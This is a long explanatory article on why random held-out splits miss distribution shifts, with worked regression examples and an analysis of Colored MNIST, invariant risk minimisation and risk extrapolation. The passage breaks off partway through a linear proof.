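# Why training data can look identically distributed and still miss the shifts seen at test time

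## What identically distributed data guarantee, and what axis, coverage and magnitude mean

A distribution shift is a difference in distribution between the data a machine-learning model is trained on and the data it is used on. Developers usually evaluate a model by setting aside some of their data before training and measuring the model's error on it. This is a good way to estimate the error on more data of the same kind, but it gives no information about the error on kinds of data missing from the collection, so a model with a nearly perfect score can still do badly in use.

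Seth Herd, who spent about two decades in a lab that trained neural networks as models of the brain, gives the example of a network that learns to recognise forks from images in which every fork has three, four or five tines. Lighting and viewing angle vary, and the network does well on the images held back for testing. It is then shown a fork with two tines, or six. The new fork has many near neighbours in the training set in shape, lighting and angle, but none in number of tines, and Herd thinks the network is quite likely to get it wrong. He adds that people might also wonder whether a six-tined object is really a fork. A four-tined fork would be a milder test for a network trained only on forks with three or five tines, since four lies between familiar values. Herd offers the example as an analogy for the safety training of language models, but the problem is more general.

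### What a held-out test measures

The usual theory assumes that data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each example is drawn separately from the same distribution, like balls drawn from one urn and put back each time. Ordinary training is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The risk of a model h is its expected loss, R(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)], where x is the input, y the correct label and ℓ a measure of how wrong a prediction is. We can't compute this expectation because the distribution is unknown, so ERM picks the model with the smallest average loss over the training examples. With enough examples and no shift, a small average loss goes with a small expected loss. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) treats the absence of shift as the condition for ERM to work well.

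The average loss on the training data tends to underestimate the risk, because ERM chose the model to make that average small. Held-out examples played no part in the choice, so their average loss is an unbiased estimate of the risk. If a classifier's true error rate is 2%, its error rate on 10,000 held-out images will usually be within 0.3 percentage points of that. This guarantee applies only to the distribution the images came from.

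Suppose that every fork in the collection is steel. Two networks that agree on all steel forks but disagree on all wooden ones will have equal held-out errors on any random split, because they give the same answer on every image in the collection. Collecting more data from the same source does not help. Which of the two networks training produces depends on the training algorithm.

A widely used set of children's chest X-rays comes with a fixed official test set of 624 images. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect pneumonia from file properties such as pixel dimensions, file size and compression settings, without access to the picture. In cross-validation inside the training pool, holding out a fifth of the pool at a time, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on sick and on healthy children) was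 0.992. On the official test set it was 0.496, about chance level. The link between file format and diagnosis held throughout the training pool, so no split of the pool could show that it was accidental. Some published studies merge the official test images into the pool and split everything again, which removes the evidence of the problem.

The file-only classifier shows that a shortcut was available, but not whether real image classifiers used it. The eight pretrained image networks in the same study did far better than the file-only classifier on the official test set. They caught at least 96% of the pneumonia cases but correctly cleared only 56% to 67% of the healthy chests. The released metadata don't contain enough detail to determine what differed between the two sets of images.

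An axis of variation is one respect in which data can differ, such as tine count, material or file format. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) uses one function to give every example a value along a chosen axis and another to withhold an extreme part of the data for testing. It applies this method to about 45,000 scenes from Waymo's driving data, using models that predict where road users will go next. After a random split, one measure of error in the predicted end position was on average 0.4% worse on the test scenes than on the validation scenes. When the test set was instead the 15% of scenes with the most background agents, meaning road users irrelevant to the car's own behaviour, the error was about 20% worse. The comparison is not quite clean, because the study also deleted those background agents from the withheld scenes and made no such edit to the training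 scenes. Still, both splits used the same recordings, and the random split did not reveal the weakness. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, also warns that random splits can give optimistic estimates, and finds that no single way of splitting data is right for every purpose.

Coverage is the extent to which the training data vary along the axes that shift at test time. Magnitude is how far the data move along an axis, in training or at test time. The training forks had three to five tines, so a six-tined fork is a shift of larger magnitude along an axis with some coverage. They were all steel, so a wooden fork is a shift along an axis with no coverage. Both the six-tined fork and the wooden fork are out of distribution (OOD), meaning they come from a distribution other than the training distribution, but the two shifts need different remedies.

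### Environments, and two ways for data to look alike

Most large datasets mix data from several environments. An environment is a source or condition of data collection with its own distribution, such as one hospital or one camera. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) write the training distribution as a weighted sum, P = Σ qₑPₑ, where Pₑ is the distribution of environment e and qₑ is its share of the data. When the model is used, the shares may change while the environments stay the same, or the environments may be new. The benchmark's ten datasets cover both kinds of shift and include tumour slides from five hospitals and wildlife photographs from 323 camera traps. On all ten, standard training gives substantially worse results out of distribution than in distribution. The drop appears in all ten partly because Koh and colleagues wanted shifts that lower performance, and left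 out several candidate datasets whose shifts caused no appreciable drop. A new environment matters only if it differs in a way that affects the model's predictions.

Suppose a team pools slides from five hospitals, shuffles them and splits them at random into training and test sets. The two sets are identically distributed because both are drawn from the same mixture. The shuffle makes them alike even if the five hospitals differ widely from one another, and neither set includes slides from a sixth hospital.

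"Identically distributed" can also describe the environments themselves, not just random portions of the pool. A model bases its predictions on features it computes from the input, called its representation. Two hospitals whose slides differ in stain colour may become indistinguishable once the representation drops colour. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) makes this a goal of training. The method keeps the examples in the order they were collected and seeks a representation in which an automatic detector finds no sign of a shift along the sequence. (The detector works like a gambler who bets against the hypothesis that the data are i.i.d.; large winnings signal a shift.) Majumdar calls features that pass this test "practically iid". The hope is that such features depend little on temporary conditions. But the test uses only training data. If a robot's training tables differed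 only in their blues and greens, a representation could pass and still respond to red.

Majumdar therefore advises developers to vary as many relevant axes as they can, even if the size of the variation doesn't match what occurs in use. This advice puts coverage ahead of magnitude, and whether it is sound depends on the kind of shift and the kind of model.

Researchers classify shifts by what changes. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the relation of input to label, P(y | x), stays the same. Wooden forks are an example, as long as everyone still labels them as forks. Under concept shift, P(y | x) itself changes. The official test set introduced concept shift for the file-only pneumonia classifier, because the same file properties no longer went with the same diagnosis. (Majumdar instead defines concept shift as a change in P(x | y). The two definitions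 coincide if P(x) and P(y) both stay fixed.) *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) applies both terms to the whole family of environments, including unseen ones, which is useful because environments that agree in training may differ later.

The distinction is less clear than it looks. In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2026) point out that a distribution determines P(y | x) only on its support, roughly the region where it can produce inputs. Outside that region, any value of P(y | x) is compatible with the training distribution. If the training data contain no wooden forks, for example, there is nothing to show whether the relation of input to label has changed for them, and the usual measure of concept shift can take any value. Chen and Xia instead use optimal transport to pair test inputs with nearby training inputs, then compare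 the labels across the pairs. The result is well defined and can be estimated, but it measures something slightly different, how much labels differ between neighbours, and it becomes less informative as the nearest neighbours get further away.

Adding training environments does not help if a shortcut has the same correlation with the label in all of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the data then do not reveal that the shortcut is unstable. The same text observes that protection against every conceivable test environment is impossible, since some of them have arbitrary labels. Any guarantee about OOD performance therefore has to specify which shifts to expect.

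### Coverage and magnitude in a linear regression

Suppose a regression has two inputs, y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ε, where ε is random noise with variance σ². In training, x₁ and x₂ vary independently around zero, with variances λ₁ and λ₂. Least squares, which is ERM with squared error as the loss, estimates the two slopes from n examples. For large n, the error in the estimate of βⱼ has variance close to σ²/(nλⱼ). The estimate is less precise when there is more noise and more precise when the input varies more, much as two distant points fix the angle of a line better than two close ones.

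At test time, a slope that is off by dⱼ puts the prediction off by dⱼxⱼ. If the inputs now have variances r₁ and r₂, still around zero, the average squared error on top of the unavoidable noise is

extra error ≈ (σ²/n) × (r₁/λ₁ + r₂/λ₂).

*Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) gives the exact formula for any number d of normally distributed inputs. The formula sums over the d principal directions of the training data and uses n − d − 1 instead of n, which makes a negligible difference here.

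Suppose n = 1,000 and σ² = 1. In training, x₁ has variance 1 and x₂ has variance 0.0001, so x₂ typically lies only 0.01 from zero.

| Test data | Variance of x₁ | Variance of x₂ | Extra error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| x₂ spreads out | 1 | 1 | about 10 |
| x₁ spreads out | 100 | 0.0001 | about 0.1 |

On i.i.d. data both ratios equal 1, however small the variances, and the extra error is 2/1,000. A held-out test would therefore show an error close to the minimum the noise allows. But the estimate of β₂ is very imprecise, with a standard error of about 3.2, compared with 0.03 for β₁. The held-out test doesn't reveal this because a slope error of 3.2 multiplied by an input of 0.01 changes the prediction by only 0.03, and the noise is thirty times larger.

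When x₂ spreads out at test time, the same slope error applies to inputs of ordinary size, and the extra error jumps to ten times the noise variance. The shift in x₁ is larger in absolute terms, with typical values around 10 compared with 1 for x₂, but it adds only a hundredth as much error. The extra error depends on the size of the test variation relative to the training variation along the same axis.

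Reducing the extra error from the poor estimate of β₂ from 10 to 0.1 would take 100,000 training examples instead of 1,000. Widening the spread of x₂ in training from 0.01 to 0.1 achieves the same reduction with the original 1,000 examples, even though the training spread is still only a tenth of the spread at test time. So Majumdar's advice is right in this setting. A modest amount of variation along the neglected axis, even if unrepresentative, reduces the error as much as a hundredfold increase in data.

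If x₂ never varies in training, the data cannot determine β₂. When x₂ is always zero, β₂ drops out of every training example, so all values of β₂ fit equally well and the formula divides by zero. Software that chooses the smallest slopes among equally good fits will set β₂ to 0. If the true value is 3, the extra error at test variance 1 is then about 9, regardless of the number of training examples. If x₂ is instead fixed at another constant, its effect merges with the intercept and the result is the same.

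An axis can also be a combination of inputs. Let x₁ and x₂ each have variance 1 in training, with a correlation of 0.9999 between them. Each varies amply, but the variance along the direction in which they differ is only 0.0001. If they become independent at test time, each with its variance unchanged, the extra error is again about 10. Checking each input separately would not reveal the problem. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes the same gap in pictures. If camels appear only in deserts, the collection includes camels and other backgrounds, but no camels against those other backgrounds.

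Shifting a feature's mean has a similar effect to changing its variance. If x₁ keeps its variance of 1 but its mean moves to 10, its mean square is 101, and the extra error is about the same as for variance 100. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) derives a matching bound for linear regression, in which the extra error grows with the square of a large mean shift and is inversely proportional to n. A shift can also reduce the extra error. If x₂ stops varying at test time, the error in β₂ no longer matters and the extra error halves.

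The calculation depends on the model being simple. Tripuraneni and colleagues stress that error grows in strict proportion to the overall scale of the test inputs only in linear regression, and they find more complicated behaviour as soon as the features are nonlinear. The calculation also assumes that the true relation is a straight line.

### When the model has the wrong form

Let the truth be y = x + 0.1x², with no noise, and let x range evenly over the interval from −1 to 1 in training. Here x is the only axis, and the training data vary along it. Least squares fits the line y = x + 0.033. At x = 1 the true value is 1.1 and the line gives 1.033, an error of about 0.07. At x = 10 the truth is 20 and the line gives 10.033, an error of about 10. (The errors in the regression table are squares; the corresponding figures here would be 0.004 and 99.)

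More data from the same interval do not change the error at x = 10, because the estimate has already converged to the best available line. A held-out test would not reveal the problem either, because the line's mean squared error inside the interval is only about 0.0009. If the labels had noise of variance 1, it would take about 4,500 examples for the estimated curvature to differ from zero by two standard errors.

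Adding an x² term to the model improves the prediction at x = 10 only with enough data. With 1,000 noisy examples, the prediction has a standard error of about 10.6, so it is no more trustworthy than the straight line's. With 100,000 examples, the standard error falls to about 1, while the straight line is still off by 10. Coverage makes a large magnitude safe given enough data and a model that can take the right form.

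Neural networks mostly fail to extrapolate a curve beyond the range of their training data, even though they can approximate almost any curve within it. Xu and colleagues studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. They proved that the predictions of two-layer networks, in an idealised, infinitely wide setting, approach a straight line along every direction leading away from the origin. In their experiments with ordinary networks, the predictions began to straighten almost as soon as the inputs left the training range.

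In the same paper, Xu and colleagues show that such a network converges to the right function everywhere if the target is linear and the training data extend in every direction from the origin. When they held one input constant, or kept some inputs only positive or only negative, the extrapolation error was much larger. Linear regression can learn a linear target even from inputs that are always positive, as long as they vary independently enough to separate the slopes. So the same dataset can have adequate coverage for one type of model but not for a more flexible one.

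Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks on y = x² for x between −3 and 3 and tested them on x between −6 and 6. All the networks fitted the curve almost exactly within the training range and diverged from it just outside. A ReLU network that continues at its final slope of about 6 predicts roughly 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36. The predictions of networks with sigmoid units, whose output is bounded, levelled off in the low twenties.

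Rocha and colleagues give two conditions for success. The model must be able to express the true function exactly (representability), and the data must determine which of the expressible functions it is (observability). A ReLU network can express the absolute value |x|, and if its training data include the corner at zero, it recovers the function at any distance from them. It can also express a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but data covering only three teeth will not let it recover the other forty-seven. Rocha and colleagues conclude that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it reproduces the structure of the process behind the data. That is hard to dispute for unlimited distances, but the condition is too strict for a model that has to go only a little way past its data. For example, one of their own networks, with a smoother type of unit called GELU, stayed fairly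 close to the parabola over the range they tested.

Predictions can also fail by drifting towards a constant instead of running off along a straight line. Rocha and colleagues discuss experiments by Kang and co-workers on eight datasets with high-dimensional inputs, where this happened as the inputs became less like the training data. The constant was close to the best single guess for the training data as a whole. Rocha and colleagues think this failure is in some respects more dangerous, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible, middling answer than one that is wildly off.

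## Coloured digits: one varying axis and a much larger shift at test time

Colored MNIST is an artificial test for image classifiers. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, made it from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits. The training data in Colored MNIST vary along the axis that shifts at test time, but over a far smaller range. The environments are built by a simple rule, so a little arithmetic shows which feature each training method will learn.

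The task is to separate the digits 0 to 4 (label 0) from the digits 5 to 9 (label 1). Arjovsky and colleagues flip a random quarter of the labels, so no rule based on a digit's shape can be right more than 75% of the time. They then colour each image red or green based on its label after flipping. In training, images with label 1 are usually red and those with label 0 are usually green. This pairing holds for 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, so colour predicts the label better than the digit's shape does. At test time, the pairing holds for only 10% of images.

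| Rule | Error, 80% environment | Error, 90% environment | Error, test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Shape only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The link between colour and label differs between the two training environments, so the training data vary along the same axis that shifts at test time. But the error of a rule that predicts the label from colour differs by only 0.1 between those environments, and at test time it is 0.7 higher than in the worse of the two.

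ERM trains on the pooled environments, where predicting the label from colour gives a 15% error rate and predicting it from shape gives 25%, so its predictions follow colour. Using both features doesn't change the decisions, because colour is right more often when the two disagree. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduce each image to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and find that shape affects only the confidence of the ERM solution. That solution would be 85% accurate on held-out images from the training environments and 10% accurate in the test environment.

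### Worst-case training over mixtures

Training for the worst environment instead of the average one does not solve the problem. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) does this by minimising the largest of the training environments' risks, which also protects against every mixture, or convex combination, of them. If a mixture takes a share q of its data from the 80% environment and the rest from the 90% environment, the colour rule's error on it is 0.2q + 0.1(1 − q). That never exceeds 0.2, while the shape rule's error is always 0.25, so group DRO also leads to the colour rule. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, the solution of worst-case training is also a stationary point of a weighted average of the training risks, so in effect it is ERM with different weights.

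The failure depends on how far apart the training environments are. Majumdar tested deceptive risk minimisation on coloured digits with training agreement rates of 90% and 60%. The colour rule then errs in up to 40% of cases, so worst-case training would favour shape without any extrapolation. Averaged over the two environments, both rules err in 25% of cases, yet Majumdar's ERM network still relied almost entirely on colour, presumably because colour is easier to learn. Deceptive risk minimisation did about as well on this version as Arjovsky and colleagues' method, although it was not told where one environment ended and the other began.

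### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues argue that shuffling data discards useful information. Shuffling together digits from different writers in MNIST, for example, hides which features are stable across writers. Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) keeps the environments separate and looks for a predictor that is invariant across them.

The method splits a model into a representation Φ and a classifier w that turns the features into a prediction. It minimises the total training risk, subject to the condition that the same w is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every training environment. For the usual losses, this means that the average label for given features, E[Y | Φ(X)], is the same in every environment. Colour fails this condition because a red image has label 1 with probability of about 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other, so no single predicted probability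 is right in both. Shape meets it because an image of a high digit has label 1 with probability 0.75 in both.

Checking the condition requires solving one optimisation problem inside another. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore train with an approximation, IRMv1, which minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ].

Here Φ is the whole model and w is a dummy number that multiplies its output. If a slightly larger or smaller w would reduce the loss in some environment, the model is under- or overconfident there, and the squared slope of the loss with respect to w adds a penalty. λ sets the penalty's weight.

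For the two-bit version, Kamath and colleagues prove that any two distinct training environments are enough for the ideal form of IRM to identify every predictor that is invariant over the whole range of colour rates. Agreement rates of 80% and 81% would do. So for ideal IRM only coverage matters here, and the magnitude of the training variation does not. (With many environmental features instead of one, two environments may be too few, and IRM can then provably fail.)

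The size of the differences between training environments matters again when the data are finite. Kamath and colleagues shifted the rates in three training environments by up to half a percentage point to imitate sampling error. When they enforced the penalty exactly, the only remaining solution was a model that always outputs zero. A moderate λ tolerates such discrepancies, but the differences between environments still have to be large enough to distinguish from sampling error.

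### Extrapolating from the training environments

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, assume that differences between training environments show how the data may shift at test time, but that the test shifts may be larger. REx therefore covers affine combinations of the training environments, in which the weights add up to 1 but some can be negative. A mixture is the special case with no negative weights.

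The test environment of Colored MNIST is exactly such a combination: 8 times the 80% environment minus 7 times the 90% environment. For the colour rule's error,

8 × 0.2 − 7 × 0.1 = 0.9.

The whole test distribution is the same weighted combination of the two training distributions. Risk is an average over a distribution, so a fixed model's test risk is 8 times its risk in the 80% environment minus 7 times its risk in the 90% environment. An earlier workshop version of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* confirms that a straight line through a trained network's two training risks accurately predicts its risk at other colour rates.

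The two training environments are therefore enough to calculate the failure in advance, but only if one already knows how far to extrapolate. The calculation also magnifies sampling error. With 25,000 fresh images from each training environment, the colour rule's predicted test error would have a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for a direct measurement on 25,000 test images.

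Minimax REx minimises the risk of the worst affine combination in which no weight is below a chosen limit, λmin. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), the preprint of the same paper, gives the objective as

R_MM = max Σₑ λₑRₑ, subject to Σₑ λₑ = 1 and every λₑ ≥ λmin,

which equals

(1 − mλmin) × maxₑ Rₑ + λmin × Σₑ Rₑ,

where m is the number of training environments. Setting λmin to 0 gives group DRO. With two environments and λmin = −a, the worse environment gets weight 1 + a and the better one gets −a. The colour rule then scores 0.2(1 + a) − 0.1a = 0.2 + 0.1a, and the shape rule still scores 0.25. Shape wins once a exceeds 0.5.

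| λmin | Lowest colour agreement allowed for | Worst error, colour rule | Worst error, shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| −0.5 | 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −3 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| −7 | 10% | 0.9 | 0.25 |

The same data and the same network thus give a colour classifier or a shape classifier, depending on how large a shift the developer assumes. The assumption doesn't have to be accurate. A developer who allows for agreement slightly below 75% gets a rule that also works at 10%. (Anchor regression, a method for linear models, also has a setting for the size of the shifts.)

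The switch is less abrupt when the loss also depends on confidence, as squared error and cross-entropy do. Between −0.5 and −3, the best solution classifies by shape but is more confident when colour agrees. It ignores colour completely at −3 and below, where the permitted environments include one in which colour predicts the label no better than chance.

Some of the permitted combinations are not possible datasets. Twice the 90% environment minus the 80% environment gives 100% agreement, and extrapolating further gives the mismatched images a negative probability. This does no harm here, because neither rule has its worst error at that end of the range. Krueger and colleagues leave open how negative probabilities affect the optimisation in general.

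They also propose a simpler variant, V-REx, which penalises the variance of the training risks. It minimises

Σₑ Rₑ + β × Var(R₁, …, Rₘ).

The colour rule has risks of 0.2 and 0.1, with sum 0.3 and variance 0.0025, so it scores 0.3 + 0.0025β. The shape rule scores 0.5 for every β, so it is preferred once β exceeds 80. Here β replaces λmin, but is harder to interpret as the size of a shift. Like minimax REx, V-REx can increase the risk in the easiest environment to bring it closer to the risks in the others. This is necessary on the coloured digits, since moving from colour to shape raises the average training error from 15% to 25%.

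### Measured accuracies

Krueger and colleagues used the same training settings as Arjovsky and colleagues and changed only the penalty. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Group DRO | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| IRM (IRMv1) | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Minimax REx | 72.4 | 66.1 |
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
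| Best possible invariant predictor | 75 | 75 |

The results closely match the arithmetic. At test time, ERM and group DRO do far worse than guessing, and the other three methods come within a few points of a network given no colour information. No rule based on colour and shape can exceed 85% accuracy on the training data, but ERM does, so its network must have memorised some of the images.

The comparison favours IRM and REx because settings were chosen using the test environment. According to Kamath and colleagues, Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRMv1 and kept the network with the best minimum accuracy across all three environments, but chose ERM's settings arbitrarily. The workshop version of the REx paper itself calls the task unsuitable for benchmarking for this reason.

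Krueger and colleagues found that the penalty works best if its weight rises sharply after about 100 passes through the data. If the weight rises too early, the penalty pushes the network towards a constant output before the network has learned any useful features. If it rises too late, the network has already memorised so many images that its risk is close to zero in every environment, and the penalty has nothing to correct.

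Kamath and colleagues repeated the IRM experiment with 100 random settings for each method. IRMv1 still had clearly lower test loss than ERM. But the network that scored best on the training objective did notably worse at test time than a model that always outputs zero. So IRMv1 can find the shape rule, but a developer with only training data may not be able to tell which run has found it.

DomainBed, a benchmark suite for this kind of generalisation, includes a version of the coloured digits. Krueger and colleagues ran V-REx on it, selecting settings on held-out data from the training environments, and V-REx scored 52.1%. They compared this with the scores reported by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who introduced the suite, of 52.0% for ERM and 51.8% for IRM. (DomainBed holds out each of the three environments in turn and averages the results, which is why ERM does not score 17%.) The advantage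 of IRM and REx over ERM disappeared when settings were chosen without test data.

Krueger and colleagues also added covariate shift by making the two training environments differ in class balance, the frequency of particular digits, or the frequency of two shades of each colour. V-REx beat IRM in all three variants with the standard settings. They then tried 340 random settings at each level of imbalance. V-REx was more robust than IRM when the imbalance was severe, but most settings failed for both. IRM never beat guessing, and V-REx did so in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials on the three variants respectively.

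These results all come from tasks where colour is the stronger cue in training. Kamath and colleagues also examine the two-bit problem with shape as the stronger cue, by reducing label noise to 10% and setting colour agreement to 80% and 75% in training. At 10% colour agreement, the squared-error loss is 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for ideal IRM, but 0.38 for IRMv1 with an unlimited penalty.

IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling the output would help, and a particular blend of shape and colour passes that check in every environment. Adding training environments doesn't remove the problem as long as colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time in each of them. The three solutions make the same yes-or-no decisions, so the problem affects only their confidence. In a standard network, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM on this version of the task.

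### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the test, and IRM still beats ERM on it. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) reports test accuracies of 30.9% for ERM, 64.7% for IRMv1, and 68.1% for IRMv1 with an added variance penalty inspired by extrapolation. This large gain does not carry over to PACS, a set of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches whose environments differ in less controlled ways. There, ERM scores 76.7% and the same two versions of IRMv1 score 75.5% and 75.9%.

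*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) gives a theoretical account that helps to explain why the penalties rarely remove colour completely. In simple models, V-REx gradually shrinks the network's reliance on a shortcut but leaves some at any finite penalty strength. Under Group DRO, reliance can get stuck above zero, and with IRM a stronger penalty doesn't always mean less reliance. Some other penalties, such as one that matches the environments' average features, can eliminate a shortcut at a finite strength. Experiments with small networks broadly agree with these predictions. Wang and colleagues also find that penalties damage the stable features sooner with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192, because small samples give noisier estimates of how environments differ.

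A good score in one test environment does not guarantee a good score in others. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) estimates the worst error each predictor could have in a target environment that assigns colours differently. The estimates are about 0.95 for ERM, 0.90 for group DRO and 0.65 for IRM, so even IRM's estimated worst-case error is higher than that of random guessing.

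Newer protocols also try to avoid using test data to choose settings. *GRIT* (2025) uses separate digits for the two training environments, for validation and for testing, and shows the validation digits at colour agreement rates of 90%, 80% and 70%. The 70% version is slightly outside the training range. Over the three versions, the colour rule's average error is 0.2, which is lower than the shape rule's, but its worst error is 0.3, which is higher. A developer would therefore keep the colour rule if selecting by average error but the shape rule if selecting by worst-case error.

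### Noisy environments and attributes that never varied

REx treats any difference in risk as a sign of a shift that might grow, but some environments are simply harder. Suppose a model predicts y from one of its causes, x₁, and one of its effects, x₂, where y = x₁ + noise and x₂ = y + further noise. For the prediction αx₁ + βx₂ (with β now a slope), the mean squared error is

(α + β − 1)²σ₁² + (β − 1)²σ_y² + β²σ₂²,

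where σ₁² is the variance of x₁ and σ_y² and σ₂² are the variances of the two noise terms. If only σ₂² differs between environments, the errors can be equal only when β is 0. The model then relies on the cause, as it should. If only σ_y² differs, equal errors require β = 1, and minimising the rest gives α = 0. REx then relies entirely on the effect, which is the feature most likely to mislead in a new environment. Krueger and colleagues found the corresponding failure in experiments. IRM handles this case well, because extra noise in y doesn't change the best prediction from x₁.

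Colored MNIST also suits REx unusually well, because the test environment lies exactly on the line through the two training environments. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of environments that varies continuously but changes direction partway. Even infinitely many training environments from the first quarter of the family's range are not enough to identify the predictors that are invariant over the whole range.

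Neither method can protect against a change in an attribute that was constant in training. If every training digit has a black background, no affine combination of the training environments, such as 8 times one minus 7 times the other, includes a digit on a white background. IRM has the same gap because a feature that never varies cannot violate its condition.

The link between colour and label can stay constant throughout the training data. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) reports results with a single training environment, in which colour agrees with the label 95% of the time, and a test environment in which it agrees 5% of the time. With only one training environment, the variance in V-REx is always zero and group DRO has no second risk to compare. ERM, IRM, V-REx and group DRO all scored about 5%, the same as predicting from colour alone, and choosing their settings with test data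 made no difference. The paper's own method reached 69% with settings chosen on test data and 21% without.

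## A representation that makes every training environment look the same and still fails

In Colored MNIST, only one feature, colour, changed its relation to the label, and two training environments were enough for ideal IRM to rule it out. Most data have many such features. Slides from two hospitals may differ in stain, scanner and tissue thickness, and a model can combine these features so that the differences between the two hospitals cancel out. The combination then looks stable in training but fails at a third hospital where the differences don't cancel.

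Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) calculated in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that, for linear models, ruling out every such combination takes one more environment than the number of features that change. For non-linear models they found no such threshold, and IRM can fail unless the training environments roughly cover the possible environments.

### The model

The label y is +1 or −1, and two groups of hidden features depend on it:

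u = y·a + noise of variance τ² (invariant features)

v = y·μₑ + noise of variance σₑ² (environmental features)

The noise is normally distributed and independent across features. The vector a and the variance τ² are the same in every environment, while μₑ and σₑ² are specific to environment e. The learner receives only an input x = f(u, v), such as an image. Since f never gives the same x for two different pairs (u, v), both groups of features can in principle be recovered from x. Rosenfeld and colleagues also assume infinitely many examples from each environment, so any failure comes from the environments or the training objective, not from sampling error.

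The goal is the optimal invariant predictor, the best classifier that uses only u. Its error is the same in every environment, and if μₑ can take any value, no other predictor has a lower worst-case error. A predictor that also uses v can do better in training, but it fails if μₑ changes sign.

If a single feature has mean y·c and variance s², and the two labels are equally common, the log-odds that y is +1 are 2c/s² times the feature. The best linear classifier therefore has coefficient 2c/s². IRM requires the same classifier to be best in every environment, and a single feature meets this condition if c/s² is the same in all of them.

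### Two environments and a misleading projection

Suppose there is one invariant feature, with a = 1, and two environmental features. All variances are 1 and the labels are balanced. The environmental mean is (2, 1) in the first training environment and (1, 2) in the second.

Neither environmental feature meets IRM's condition alone. The best coefficient for the first feature is 4 in one environment and 2 in the other, and the reverse is true for the second. But the projection of v onto the direction (1, 1)/√2, which is the sum of the two features divided by √2 to keep the variance at 1, has mean 3/√2 ≈ 2.12 in both environments. Its joint distribution with the label is exactly the same in both, so no test on the projected data could tell the environments apart.

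The table gives accuracies in per cent, including for a test environment with mean (−2, −1).

| Features used | Mean (2, 1) | Mean (1, 2) | Test mean (−2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| Projection | 98.3 | 98.3 | 1.7 |
| Both | 99.0 | 99.0 | 6.8 |

With linear predictors, all the main methods from the coloured digits lead to the predictor in the last row. The two means mirror each other, so ERM weights the two environmental features equally. The resulting predictor makes the best possible use of the invariant feature and the projection in each environment separately, so it already meets IRM's condition. Its risk is also the same in both environments, so Group DRO has no worse environment to upweight, and the variance penalty in V-REx is zero whatever its weight.

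The two training means differ by (1, −1), so the training environments vary only along that direction. Moving any distance along it leaves the projection unchanged. At a test mean of (10, −7), for example, the projection would still be 98.3% accurate. But the projection measures position along (1, 1), where the training environments do not vary, and the test environment has moved 4.24 standard deviations in that direction from the first training environment.

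### The linear proof

The example generalises to d environmental features and m training environments as long as m is no larger than d. The aim is a direction p for which

p·μₑ = c·σₑ² in every environment,

with the same constant c throughout. This is a system of m equations in d unknowns, and it has a solution if the means are linearly independent. Scale p to length 1 and choose the solution with the largest c. The projection p·v then has mean y·c·σₑ² and variance σₑ², so its best coefficient is 2c in every environment. It meets IRM's condition, and adding it to the invariant features lowers the training risk because it carries extra information about the label. The best solution to IRM's objective must therefore use environmental features.

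If the variances differ, the projected data are not identically distributed, since environments with more noise also have larger means. The same classifier is still best in every environment, which is all IRM checks. A slightly different projection, with p·μₑ = c·σₑ, has the same error rate in every environment, so V-REx does not penalize it if risk means error rate.

For the other half of the theorem, let a linear representation be Φ = Au + Bv, where A and B are matrices. The task is to show that B must be zero once there are enough environments. Given the label, Φ is normally distributed with mean y(Aa + Bμₑ) and covariance τ²AAᵀ + σₑ²BBᵀ. The coefficients β of the best linear classifier satisfy

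(τ²AAᵀ + σₑ²BBᵀ)β = 2(Aa + Bμₑ).

IRM requires one β to satisfy this equation in every environment. Moving the terms that depend on the environment to the left gives

σₑ²BBᵀβ − 2Bμₑ = 2Aa − τ²AAᵀβ.

The right-hand side is the same in every environment, so the left-hand side must be too. If the variances σₑ² are all equal, the first term on the left is also constant. Subtracting the equation for one environment from the equation for another then leaves

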